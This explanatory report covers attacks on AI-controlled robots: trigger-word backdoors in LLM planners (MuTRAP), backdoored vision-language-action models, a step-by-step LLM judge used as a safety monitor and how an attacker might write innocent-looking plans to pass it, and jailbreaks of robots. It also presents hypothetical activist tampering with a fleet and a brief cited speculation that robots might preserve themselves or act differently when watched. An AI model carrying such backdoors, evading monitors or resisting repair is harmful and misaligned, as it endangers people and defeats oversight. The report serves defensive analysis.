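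The parts after the planner generally can't distinguish a sensible plan from a dangerous one. For the control module, cutting an apple and cutting a hand are much the same movement in different places. Ordinary collision avoidance helps little, since a knife has to touch whatever it cuts. Sinha and colleagues use the term "semantic safety" for the missing common sense, such as knowing not to serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, which a robot cannot work out from positions and distances alone.

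### A backdoor in the planner

The Binghamton attack is a backdoor in the planner. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a request to serve an apple included a trigger word. The planner produced the usual first five steps but replaced the last one, so that the robot would cut a hand instead of the apple.

The robot, an arm on a wheeled Segway base, worked under an overhead camera at a table with toy fruit, a plastic knife and a model hand. It put the toy apple on a board, picked up the knife and brought it down on the hand. The project's web page, *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, also has a video of the robot carrying out a harmless plan from the same compromised planner. Some press coverage made the test sound more alarming than it was. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, wrongly presents it as an attack by a humanoid.

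The planner had two parts. One was a large general-purpose language model of a kind that many robots can share through a central server. The researchers assumed that the attacker could not change this model. The other part was a small set of numbers that steers the large model and is tuned for a particular job, such as household chores. The backdoor was in this smaller part. To put it there, an attacker must supply the training data for the job or have access to the tuning process. Once the robot is at work, the attacker only has to get the trigger into a request.

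In the paper, the attacker's access during training includes the data and the model's weights. Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* makes the attack sound easier. It reports Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, as saying that an attacker just needs to know the application and the model's architecture. Rakin's stronger point is that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one that a third party has trained for kitchens or warehouses. The attacker could then be a dishonest supplier, one of its employees or someone who had broken into its systems.

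The researchers tested seven openly available models, each with two triggers. The table shows how much of the harmful plan appeared when a request contained the less effective trigger, and how often harmful steps appeared when it contained neither trigger.

| Model | Harmful plan, weaker trigger | Harmful steps, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.9% | 0.0% |
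| GPT-J-6B | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| Deepseek-R1-Qwen-7B | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Deepseek-R1-Llama-8B | 97.3% | 0.2% |

The trigger scores include partial credit. The harmful plan had three steps (find the knife, grab the knife, cut the hand), and each one that appeared earned a third of a point, so a plan that stopped at grabbing the knife would score 67 per cent without harming anyone. Even at the lowest score, 97.3 per cent, the full harmful plan must have appeared at least about 92 per cent of the time, because each incomplete plan lost at least a third of a point.

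A company would probably not notice the backdoor from the robot's everyday work. The researchers had five of the models plan six chores in a simulated home, such as turning on a light or reading a book, with no trigger in the requests. Depending on the model, the clean versions succeeded in 37 to 69 per cent of attempts on average, and the backdoored versions in 45 to 71 per cent. The small improvement is probably noise, because success rates for single chores rose and fell by large amounts. With Llama-2-7B, for example, success at working on a computer fell from 97 to 62 per cent, while success at watching television rose from 5 to 51 per cent.

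Deliberate testing might be better at exposing a backdoor. In another experiment the researchers gave GPT2-Large ten triggers, and other words in the trigger's place set off the harmful plan 2.5 per cent of the time. With 20 triggers the rate was 1.6 per cent. If the 2.5 per cent rate held for words in general, a tester who added random words to 100 requests would see the harmful plan two or three times on average. But other words could set off a different backdoor less often, and a tester would have to think of adding nonsense words to requests.

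### A second model to check the plan

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same team's defence, which uses a second language model as a judge. The defence first removes from the description of the room any object that the plan does not involve, so that the judge has less to read. The judge then decides whether each step in turn is malicious, based on the step itself, the earlier steps and an up-to-date record of where things are. If the step passes, the model updates the record. If not, the robot stops, and the planner can try again with extra restrictions.

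PROTEA's record matters when the harm is spread over several steps. Putting medicine in a box and throwing away a box are each harmless, so a judge that looked at each step alone would allow both. The record shows that the medicine is in the box, so the judge can detect that the last step would throw the medicine away. The researchers had a real robot carry out this plan to show that it was physically possible, but they measured detection on written plans.

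For those measurements they started with 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviour into them, drawing on 91 sequences they had written by hand. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. These are the results for three of the six models they tried as judges:

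| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan at once | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Alarms that were correct, whole plan at once | Alarms that were correct, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With these models, PROTEA caught no more harmful plans than the simpler method and raised many more false alarms. The judges flagged single steps as suspicious, such as walking towards a bin or turning on a second light. PROTEA was much more useful with the other three models. When they read the whole plan at once, Llama-3.3-70B caught 79 per cent of the harmful plans, Mixtral-8x22B 53 per cent and Phi-4 51 per cent. Going step by step raised all three figures substantially. The researchers conclude that the best method depends on the model.

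Shiqi Zhang, who worked on both papers, calls PROTEA "reasonably accurate" in Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. That is a fair description of how well it detects harmful plans, but a generous one given its false alarms. The paper gives the share of alarms that were correct, but an owner would care more about how often a harmless chore sets one off. The second figure depends on how many of the test plans were harmless. If half were, the Grok-3-mini judge would have wrongly stopped about 43 of every 100 harmless plans with PROTEA, compared with about 7 when it read the whole plan at once. At the higher rate, a robot that did 20 harmless chores a day would stop needlessly eight or nine times, and most owners would soon switch the judge off.

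The defence also assumes that the judge is trustworthy. A company that buys its planner from a supplier may well buy the judge too. If both come from the same compromised supplier, the judge could also have a backdoor. Using different suppliers would reduce that risk.

The tests did not include a planner with the MuTRAP backdoor. PROTEA would probably catch a step as blatant as cutting a hand, but so would a fixed rule that the robot may cut only food. Such a rule is simple and works whatever the planner writes. It would not stop the plan involving the medicine, though, because a household robot has to be allowed to take every step in it. Altaweel and colleagues also object that someone has to write such rules for each setting, and that they usually don't carry over to new ones.

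PROTEA needs a written plan, which a vision-language-action model may not provide. In *SILENTDRIFT*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in such models by altering less than 2 per cent of the training data. On a standard set of simulated tasks, the attack succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time, and without the trigger the robot still completed 95.3 per cent of its tasks. The altered movements looked just like normal ones, so a person watching might not notice the attack either.

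### Ordinary requests that end in a collision

In October 2026, Bao, Li and colleagues reported in *Not an Accident* that a robot can do harm even when its AI model has no backdoor and every request is reasonable. They studied safety filters, programs that sit between a robot's controller and its motors and change any movement that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. Some filters come with a mathematical guarantee against collisions. They show that this guarantee holds only if the filter's settings suit the task and the room, and that no general method exists for choosing settings that always do.

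The attacker in the study is an ordinary user, such as a hospital visitor who asks a robot to fetch a glass of water while it is delivering medicine. The attacker can't hack the robot, touch it or deceive its sensors, but has to know a lot beforehand, including how the filter is set, where the obstacles are and what the robot is already doing. Buying a robot of the same model would help the attacker learn how the filter is set.

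Each task is safe by itself, but when the robot does the added task and then returns to the original one, it hits an obstacle or gets stuck. The researchers found such cases in simulation for all seven filters they tested. They then tried one case per filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, and the failures occurred there too.

The researchers don't know how common vulnerable situations are. To measure how easily an attacker could find a harmful request, they used 35 simulated situations already confirmed to be vulnerable. Random guessing worked about a third of the time, and their search tool found 1.86 times as many attacks (the paper's abstract says three times). These results don't measure the risk in a randomly chosen room. The tests on the G1 were also simple, since the robot moved only its upper body and there was one fixed obstacle.

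This attack is hard to classify as tampering because the visitor is allowed to make requests. It would also be hard to prove, since the robot's records would show two permitted tasks and a collision. An innocent visitor could in principle cause the same accident by asking for water at the wrong moment, so makers have a reason to fix the problem even if they doubt anyone would exploit it.

One fix is to stop new requests from interrupting tasks already scheduled. This makes the robot less flexible, and in a hospital a long queue behind every delivery could be a nuisance. Stopping the robot when it touches something is less straightforward, because an emergency stop can itself make a humanoid fall. Bao and colleagues think a complete solution requires filters that look further ahead, and how to build these is an open research problem.

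### Supply chain or conversation

The survey by Gong and colleagues sorts attacks by where the problem enters the system, which may be far from where the harm appears. It uses four layers: the AI model; the robot's own chain from camera to motors; the supporting services, such as cloud servers and software suppliers; and the wider effects on law and public trust. MuTRAP and SILENTDRIFT therefore belong to the model layer, even though the arm would cause the injury. The collision-filter attack belongs to the robot's own chain because the planner works correctly.

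The access an attack requires is a more useful guide to who could carry it out. MuTRAP and SILENTDRIFT both require access to the supply chain, meaning the data or training behind the model, which few outsiders have. However, Sinha and colleagues note that roboticists often can't see what went into the base models they adopt, so a company might not know if an outsider had gained that access. Such a backdoor could also reach every robot that uses the same tuned model, although the trigger would still have to reach each robot separately.

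Other attacks need only a conversation with the robot. Jailbreaks are requests worded to get around a model's safety rules. In 2024, University of Pennsylvania researchers used them to make three AI-controlled systems, including a Unitree Go2, accept harmful tasks every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers jailbreak AI robots to run over pedestrians*. The collision-filter attack also works through ordinary requests but takes far more preparation than a jailbreak.

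### From the laboratory to products

None of these papers describes an attack on a robot in use, and it is uncertain how well their results would apply to one. The models in the MuTRAP tests were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and one of them, GPT2-Large, dates from 2019. The researchers could not test proprietary models, and all their tasks were household chores. Size alone is unlikely to protect newer models, since larger language models were no harder to backdoor in the study of planted documents, at least up to 13 billion parameters. The two DeepSeek models, which reason before they answer, resisted better than the others by only about two percentage points.

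A bigger difference is that the test planners were unreliable. Even the best of them failed at about 30 per cent of its chores in simulation, and nobody could sell a robot that did that. A product would need a better planner and probably more checks, such as limits on force and on which objects the robot may cut, and some of those checks might stop the MuTRAP plan. The demonstration was also easy for the robot, because the hand lay still on the table, whereas a person would pull theirs away. Even so, a robot waving a real knife near someone could hurt them without aiming well.

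An attacker would also need a reason to prefer the backdoor to simpler methods. Someone already in the kitchen could use the knife directly. A hidden trigger is more useful to an attacker who is far away and can get text into the robot's requests, or who wants the injury to look like a malfunction. Both are possible, but the experiments did not test the extra step that each requires.

The PROTEA results may soon be out of date, because the judges were mostly small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well catch more harmful plans with fewer false alarms. But the harmful plans came from the researchers, and an attacker who knew that a judge was reading the plan would try to write one that looked more innocent.

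The collision-filter study is closer to a product in one respect, because anyone can buy the G1. But the filters came from a research testbed, and the study doesn't show that any humanoid on sale uses one of them with the same settings. It also left out the errors a robot makes in judging its own position and the distance to obstacles, which could spoil a carefully prepared attack or cause a collision without one.

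## Hypothetical cases: a robot fleet altered by activists

No activist group is known to have altered a fleet of robots, but people have imagined something close to it for more than a century. *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1920), the play that introduced the word "robot" to English, is about a factory that makes artificial workers out of synthetic flesh and a visitor who wants to free them.

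### The reformer in *R.U.R.*

In the English version (Capek, 1923), Helena Glory comes to the factory on behalf of the Humanity League, which has over 200,000 members and wants robots to be paid and treated like human beings. Harry Domin, the general manager, isn't worried. Nearly a hundred missionaries, anarchists and other reformers have already come, and he lets them all preach to the robots, who remember everything but have no desires. When Helena asks, a robot typist named Sulla says she would let herself be cut to pieces.

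Helena marries Domin and stays. About seven years later she persuades Dr Gall, who runs the experimental department, to make some robots differently. He secretly makes a few hundred this way and says he mainly changed their "irritability". The company has not agreed to this, so it is tampering by an insider at an activist's request.

Helena thinks that robots who were a little more human would understand people and couldn't hate them. But Radius, one of the new robots, tells her he wants to be "master over people". The factory's rule is to destroy any robot that has such an outburst, and Gall warns her that keeping this one is dangerous, but she has Radius spared. He later leads the robots that storm the factory. By the epilogue, robots have killed everyone on earth except one builder.

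The characters disagree about whether Gall's change caused the revolt. Gall thinks it explains everything. Busman, the business manager, works out that only one robot in a million had the change, and calls it "of no consequence whatsoever". He blames the number of robots, which the company kept making because customers kept ordering them. People had also given robots guns to put down American workers who were smashing them, and governments then used robots as soldiers. Both explanations could be partly right. A few hundred resentful robots could do little alone, but they could give orders to hundreds of millions of others that had no wish to revolt but were used to obeying.

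Helena's other attempt to help also goes wrong. People have stopped having children, which she blames on robots doing all the work, so she burns the only instructions for making robots. She doesn't know that the managers are counting on those papers to bargain for their lives. Without the papers, the robots can't make more of themselves and will die out within 20 years.

Helena's mistake is believable, although a play isn't evidence of how real robots would behave and Čapek needed a catastrophe for his third act. She judged the change by what she hoped it would do, and Gall made it even though he knew it might end badly.

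### Acting for robots

Real activists have so far resembled the play's American workers, who act against robots, more than Helena, who acts on the robots' behalf. Safe Street Rebel, Carolyn Marvin and the organisers of Poison Fountain objected to the machines or the companies behind them, and Palestine Action broke drones because of what it believed they were for.

Someone who wants robots off the pavement can block or break them, but an activist who thinks robots are mistreated has no reason to break one. That activist would more likely alter the robot so that it could refuse orders, or copy its AI model to somewhere the owner can't reach.

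People disagree about whether an AI system can be mistreated. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that some systems may realistically matter morally in the near future. They recommend that AI companies assess their systems and prepare policies, but make no recommendations to outsiders who might want to free an AI system. Joanna Bryson argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that robots are tools and that people should not treat them as persons.

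There seems to be no well-known case of anyone altering a robot or an AI model without permission for the system's benefit, though a stolen copy of a model would be easy to hide. The best-known act on behalf of an AI system was a breach of confidentiality. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, published conversations with it, and Google dismissed him. Some people who jailbreak chatbots say they are liberating them, but a jailbreak affects one conversation and does not change the model.

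An advocate could argue that if a robot really suffered, its owner's permission would matter little. People who took animals out of laboratories or helped slaves escape reasoned similarly. But it is hard to know what a robot wants. Slaves could say that they wanted to leave, whereas Sulla says she would accept being dissected. Activists should leave her alone unless they doubt her answer, and then they have no other way to learn what she wants.

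If someone changes a robot so that it wants freedom, it will then ask for freedom, but that shows only that the change worked, not that the robot wanted freedom before. The change could even cause the suffering it was meant to end. In the play, Gall plans to give robots a sense of pain so that they stop damaging themselves, and he admits that they will be less happy.

### Europol's scenario for 2035

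Europol's Innovation Lab published a report on robots, drones and policing on 8 December 2025, according to *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (Riehle, 2026). *EU police warn of looming 'Robocop-style dystopia' within decade* (Stevens, 2025) quotes a passage from the report set in the future, in which a spate of "bot-bashing" in city centres, from graffiti to targeted arson, has started a debate about "robot rights". In this scenario, small faults, such as a hospital robot giving the wrong medicine, become national scandals, and populists call on governments to "put people first".

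That article's headline is misleading, because Europol did not predict this. A spokesman said the aim was to "anticipate plausible future scenarios", and Hart, a reporter for The Verge, also describes the report as foresight rather than a firm prediction. Europol's actual forecast is much broader. Van der Hoeven summarises it in *Europol Warns* as robots and drones increasingly affecting both crime and policing.

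The bot-bashing and the officers who carry "RoboFreezer guns" are fictional, but other parts of the report concern the present. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Europol observes that drug cartels and extremist groups are already training with cheap drones, and that police in countries including Britain and Belgium have begun using net guns and laser weapons against drones.

Bot-bashing is the least far-fetched part of that fiction, since people had burned robotaxis before the report came out. Europol also suggests that "displaced workers" in poor areas with high unemployment could attack robots. This is more doubtful, because most real attackers have given no reason, and Marvin, who does protest about lost jobs, is retired. Mass unemployment could change that.

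Denis Niezgoda of Locus Robotics told the Telegraph that technical and regulatory barriers make the more extreme scenarios unlikely by 2035. He has a commercial reason to be reassuring, and his examples were robot police and the end of work, not vandalism.

Europol also warns that hackers could take over care robots to collect information about vulnerable adults and children, or to manipulate them. That is closer to an attack on a fleet, since the vacuum cases showed that a single credential can give access to robots in thousands of homes. Europol's warning is about criminals and terrorists, but people with no wish to harm anyone could also do a lot of damage.

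### A thousand robots stop

This case and its numbers are invented. A company has 1,000 humanoid robots working in warehouses, private homes and care homes. Activists who object to robots taking people's jobs get into the company's cloud service and change the robots' software so that every robot stops at ten o'clock on a weekday morning. They want headlines and don't want anyone to get hurt.

Most of the robots stop beside a shelf or a sink and do no harm. But suppose that 2 per cent of them, or 20 robots, are carrying a heavy load, on stairs or supporting a person. These robots might fall, drop something or let go of someone. If each of these stops has a one-in-ten chance of injuring a person, the expected number of injuries is two. The chance that none of the 20 stops injures anyone is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, so there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one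 person gets hurt.

| Share of robots in a dangerous position | Dangerous stops | Expected injuries | Chance of at least one injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 2% | 20 | 2 | 88% |
| 5% | 50 | 5 | 99.5% |

The share of robots in a dangerous position depends heavily on where they work. Suppose 600 are in warehouses, 300 in private homes and 100 in care homes. If 1 per cent of the robots in warehouses and private homes are in a dangerous position, and 11 per cent of those in care homes, there would be 6 dangerous stops in warehouses, 3 in private homes and 11 in care homes. Care homes would account for more than half of the dangerous stops, with only a tenth of the robots. Activists who knew this could leave the care homes out, but the other nine dangerous stops would still carry a 61 per cent chance of an injury.

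Members of Safe Street Rebel could look through a car's windows before putting a cone on it, and they still once missed a passenger. Someone who stops 1,000 robots at once can't look at any of them first. Data from the robots would help only partly, because the danger of an action can depend on things their sensors don't record. Sinha and colleagues give the example of turning off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance.

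### A refused task or a changed goal

The activists could do less harm by making the robots refuse only one task. If they object to surveillance, for example, they could make the robots refuse to film people. If the refusal applies only to jobs that haven't started, it won't make a robot stop partway through a job in a dangerous place, such as on the stairs.

However, the robot's AI model has to recognise the forbidden task, and it will sometimes be wrong. If each robot does 50 jobs a day and the model wrongly refuses 1 per cent of them, the fleet turns down 500 legitimate jobs a day. For example, a robot could refuse to check on a care-home resident who has fallen because it can't look at her without filming her. Staff would notice a mass stop immediately, but they might take weeks to see a pattern in scattered refusals.

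The effects of changing the robots' goals, as Helena tried to do, are the hardest of these to predict. If activists retrained the model to put the robots' own welfare before their orders, nobody could list in advance what such a robot would do, so there would be no share to multiply by 1,000. The experiment with the Terminator's goals showed that the result can be far from what the trainer intended.

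Sinha and colleagues raise the more general concern that even a system with harmless goals has a reason to keep itself running. They add that a robot might behave differently when people are watching. If so, altered robots could work against the company's attempts to repair them. This is speculative, and a clumsy attempt to retrain today's robots would more likely produce robots that do their chores badly.

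### The first hour

In the mass-stop case, the company knows within seconds that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't know the cause. A faulty update would look the same, and Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan stopped together with no sign of tampering.

The staff can start helping the 20 robots in dangerous positions before they know the cause. Suppose the company has 25 remote operators, who each need four minutes per robot. Going through all 1,000 robots in random order would take 160 minutes, so a robot leaning on a patient would wait about 80 minutes on average. If the operators instead start with the robots that were last carrying a load, climbing stairs or touching a person, they can help all 20 straight away. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots which ask for help too readily can overwhelm their operators, and in this case every robot needs help at once.

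Sorting the robots this way works only if their last reports were accurate, and the activists' change may have affected those reports too. Someone should therefore also call the care homes, where a nurse can quickly see whether a robot is holding somebody.

By half past ten the company is trying to isolate the problem by cancelling the credentials the activists used and blocking all new updates and commands, except those from its own operators. Cutting the robots off from the network completely would be more thorough, but the operators would lose the cameras and controls they are using to help. Staff also copy the server records before resetting anything, because the records should show which robots received the change.

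### Whether to shut down the rest

Suppose the company has another 4,000 robots that are still working normally. Somebody will suggest shutting them all down in case they were altered in the same way. If 2 per cent of them are in dangerous positions, an immediate shutdown would cause 80 dangerous stops, four times as many as the activists caused, and about eight injuries.

If the worst the activists can do is stop robots, an immediate shutdown makes no sense, because the company would be doing the same harm itself. Even with a one-in-five chance that the other 4,000 will stop too, waiting leads to only 1.6 expected injuries, a fifth of the eight expected from an immediate shutdown. The company would do better to tell each robot to put down its load, help anyone it is holding into a chair, then sit down and take no new jobs. If 95 per cent of the 80 robots can stop safely after ten minutes,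 a shutdown then would cause four dangerous stops and 0.4 expected injuries. The activists' change might still take effect during those ten minutes, but that risk is small compared with the harm from shutting down at once.

An immediate remote shutdown is more useful when the robots are doing something worse than stopping. If they were swinging their arms at people or infecting each other over Bluetooth, every minute of delay could mean more people hurt or more robots infected, and the company could not phone all the owners in time.

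The maker's shutdown command is also an obvious target. Activists who got hold of it could stop the whole fleet without altering any software. An intruder could already stop a single Vision 60 through its emergency stop. A company can reduce the danger by requiring two employees to approve a mass shutdown, or by limiting its speed. At 50 robots a minute, a false command would take 20 minutes to reach all 1,000. If staff blocked it after the first minute, only about one robot would have stopped in a dangerous position. The limit would also slow a real emergency shutdown, so somebody has to be able to lift it.

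The company could also divide the fleet into four groups of 250 with separate credentials, so that an activist who stole one credential would cause about five dangerous stops instead of 20. In *R.U.R.*, Domin plans a crueler form of division after the revolt begins. He wants to build a factory in every country, with robots that speak different languages and hate each other, so that they can never unite.

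A remote shutdown can also fail, because an attacker with root access can make a robot ignore the command. A switch on the robot that cuts power to the motors works whatever the software does. But someone has to be in the room to press it, and a standing humanoid will probably fall over when it loses power.

### Telling owners and clearing the robots

By noon the activists have published a statement saying they meant no harm and changed nothing else. The company can't rely on this even if the activists are sincere, because they may have misunderstood their own code, and someone else may have got in the same way.

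The company needs to tell owners that intruders have altered their robot, that they should keep people away from it and not restart it, and what the company hasn't yet found out. A phone call or text message is safer than the robot's speaker or app, which the intruders may control. The company shouldn't play down what happened, as Amazon did at first when an outsider altered its coding assistant. The company may also have legal deadlines for reporting the attack to the authorities.

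Proving that each robot is free of tampering will probably take longest. A robot's own report that its software is normal proves little, since someone with root access can fake it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that future robots could have hardware that detects tampering. Without such hardware, technicians have to either compare each robot's software with a trusted copy, using equipment the attacker could not have reached, or erase everything and reinstall the software.

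Checking a sample of the robots isn't enough. If ten of the 1,000 still have the activists' change and technicians examine 50 at random, they have a 60 per cent chance of missing all ten. Reinstalling the software on every robot, at half an hour each, takes 500 hours of work. Twenty technicians could finish in a little over three working days, not counting travel.

Reinstalling the software is a good remedy for the mass stop, because the company has a clean copy. A change of goals is harder to repair. If the activists tampered with the model's training, the company may have no clean copy, and testing can't fully make up for that. If the model behaves well in 300 trials, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in less than 1 per cent of similar situations, but the trials could still miss a backdoor that needs a rare trigger.

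Once the company has removed the activists' changes and blocked their way in, it can return the robots to service in batches, perhaps ten on the first day and 100 on the second. The hardest decision is when to return the care home robots. They would do the most harm if the company had missed something, which is a reason to bring them back last, but the residents also need them most. If 100 care robots are out of use for three days, staff have to do 300 robot-days of lifting and washing by hand, and tired staff sometimes drop people. The company could send its technicians to the care homes first, and let the robots there carry trays and laundry for a few days before they lift anyone.

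## What the law asks of makers and forbids to outsiders

Activists who stopped a thousand robots through the maker's cloud service would be breaking hacking laws. The maker might also be breaking product laws if it had left the service badly protected. The European Union now has two relevant product laws, one on the physical safety of machines and one on the security of nearly anything that contains software.

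### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006.

Two of its requirements deal with tampering. Under Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", connecting another device to a machine, whether directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not.

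Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This duty applies as appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a bench drill needs less protection than a humanoid robot. The section also requires a log of interventions and new safety software versions. The log must cover five years after each upload, and authorities can ask to see it.

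For example, Unitree's humanoids receive their Wi-Fi password over Bluetooth. The owner's phone is a device that communicates with the machine, so the maker has to consider what happens if the phone belongs to someone else. If a stranger can gain root access from a phone, they can drive the motors, and a humanoid that moves unexpectedly next to a person is hazardous.

The Regulation lets the maker choose the remedy. Sensible measures would include a different key for each robot and a button that someone must press on the robot before it accepts a new phone. The setup program should also treat whatever the phone sends as a password, never as a command. Keeping reliable evidence of interventions is harder, because an attacker with root access can delete ordinary logs. A record that the main computer can't rewrite would be much better, but the Regulation requires only that the machine collect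 the evidence.

A maker can no longer easily argue that a Bluetooth attack on a humanoid was unforeseeable, because researchers have published UniPwn and UniBLEed.

The Regulation also requires that a failure of the wireless link or the power supply not lead to a hazardous situation or make the robot drop anything it is holding. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". These rules are hard to meet for a robot that falls over when it loses power. Where the state of the art makes an objective unreachable, the maker must get as close to it as possible.

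Many of the machines in the documented cases fall outside the Regulation. It excludes ordinary motor vehicles, and therefore robotaxis, which have their own approval rules. It also excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, which may include the Vision 60, and most household appliances for domestic use, which probably include robot vacuums. The Regulation does cover robot mowers, according to *Mähroboter*, a guide for owners from the Austrian newspaper Heute. A humanoid built for warehouses or care homes also counts as a machine under the Regulation, but the maker of one sold purely as a domestic help might try to argue that it is a household appliance.

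### What changed in 2026

Four European industry associations have asked the European Commission to postpone section 1.1.9 and the five-year log until 11 December 2027, nearly 11 months later than planned. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that the requirements are unclear and that the technical standards for meeting them will arrive too late. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports the associations' estimate that compliance costs more than €1 million per machine platform.

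The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay. According to IBF Solutions, it replied that the hazards of remote access have been known for years, and that companies still unprepared would not prepare if given more time. The associations have a fair point that a maker can't be sure what "adequately" protected means without a standard, though makers can know without one that thousands of robots shouldn't share the same key.

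The postponement does not appear to have happened. The official consolidated text of 29 May 2026 keeps the January date, and *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, still gives that date for all the requirements, including those on cybersecurity.

A larger change came in July with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Makers of AI-driven machines will no longer have to directly meet the technical requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to Eurogip, a French body concerned with workplace risks, this in principle spares makers a separate assessment under the AI Act.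 The Omnibus leaves the wording of sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 unchanged.

The new requirements could matter for attacks like MuTRAP, the hidden backdoor that made a robot arm bring a knife down on a model hand. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to guard against data poisoning and tampering with ready-made models, and the Commission has to carry that duty over into the new requirements. Whether a kitchen robot's planner would count as high-risk is less certain. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for convenience or automation is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger people is. A planner that decides where a knife goes seems to be a safety component. However, the high-risk rules generally also depend on whether the product needs an outside assessment, and many machines don't need one.

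### The Cyber Resilience Act

Because the Machinery Regulation is about injuries, section 1.1.9 would not apply to a flaw that let a stranger watch through a robot's camera but not move the robot. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law, would apply. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*, a legal briefing, says the Act covers any software or hardware product together with its remote data processing. That includes the maker's cloud service, where the DJI and Shark faults were.

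The first major duty took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Makers must report a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* sets out the deadlines. Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For an incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification. A maker that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

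Some companies will struggle with this timetable. Ilkka Turunen of the software firm Sonatype says in ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act* that the average software product depends on more than 180 outside components, and that a company can hardly meet the deadline if it must first work out which products contain the faulty one. His firm sells tools for tracking components, so he has an interest in saying this, but the same problem arose with Unitree, whose robot models shared faults because they shared code.

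Reports go through a single platform to the EU's cybersecurity agency and to a national response team. Because a collection of reports on unfixed flaws would be very useful to an attacker, a document from the Council of the European Union lets the team that receives a report delay passing it on if the information is too sensitive, if another country's team can't keep it confidential, or if the platform is compromised or unavailable.

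A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has used it on a system without the owner's permission. A researcher who breaks into her own robot and tells the maker therefore does not trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. As far as anyone knows, UniPwn and the Shark fault would never have triggered it either.

The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and products must have suitable controls against unauthorised access. Makers must fix flaws without delay and supply free security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. They must also give researchers a way to report flaws.

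The date on which a company first supplies an individual robot in the EU therefore makes a large difference to the buyer:

| First supplied in the EU | Machinery Regulation's rules on tampering | Duty to report exploited flaws | Duty to supply security updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 January 2027 | No | Yes | No |
| 20 January to 10 December 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| From 11 December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

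Some rules already cover robots in the top row. Since August 2025, EU rules on radio equipment have required internet-connected devices to protect networks and personal data. But a hotel that buys a humanoid robot in November 2027 could have no right under the Act to updates it would be entitled to if it bought the same robot a month later.

### One flaw under both laws

Suppose a South Korean company supplies humanoid robots to European hotels in January 2028, and they all accept the same Bluetooth key. The example is invented, but its dates follow from the rules.

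| Date in 2028 | What happens | What the Cyber Resilience Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 March | A researcher privately reports the flaw | Fix it without delay; no report to authorities |
| Friday 17 March, 3 p.m. | A hotel in Lyon proves that a stranger used the flaw to walk a robot into a guest | The reporting deadlines begin |
| Saturday 18 March, 3 p.m. | Staff are still investigating | Early warning |
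| Monday 20 March, 3 p.m. | Staff have confirmed the cause | Fuller notification |
| Friday 24 March | The company releases a fix | Provide it free of charge |
| Friday 7 April | Most robots have the update | Final report |

The company must also tell affected owners about the flaw and how they can protect themselves. Since it has no base in the EU, it sends its reports to the response team in the country where its authorised representative is established.

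The Machinery Regulation is relevant because the robot hit someone. French authorities would examine the robot and probably find that it fails section 1.1.9. They would require the company to correct the fault within a reasonable time. If the company didn't, they would have to restrict sales, or have the robots withdrawn or recalled. An update would usually be enough. A recall would make more sense if the stranger had installed a hidden program that blocks updates, as UniPwn's discoverers said an attacker could.

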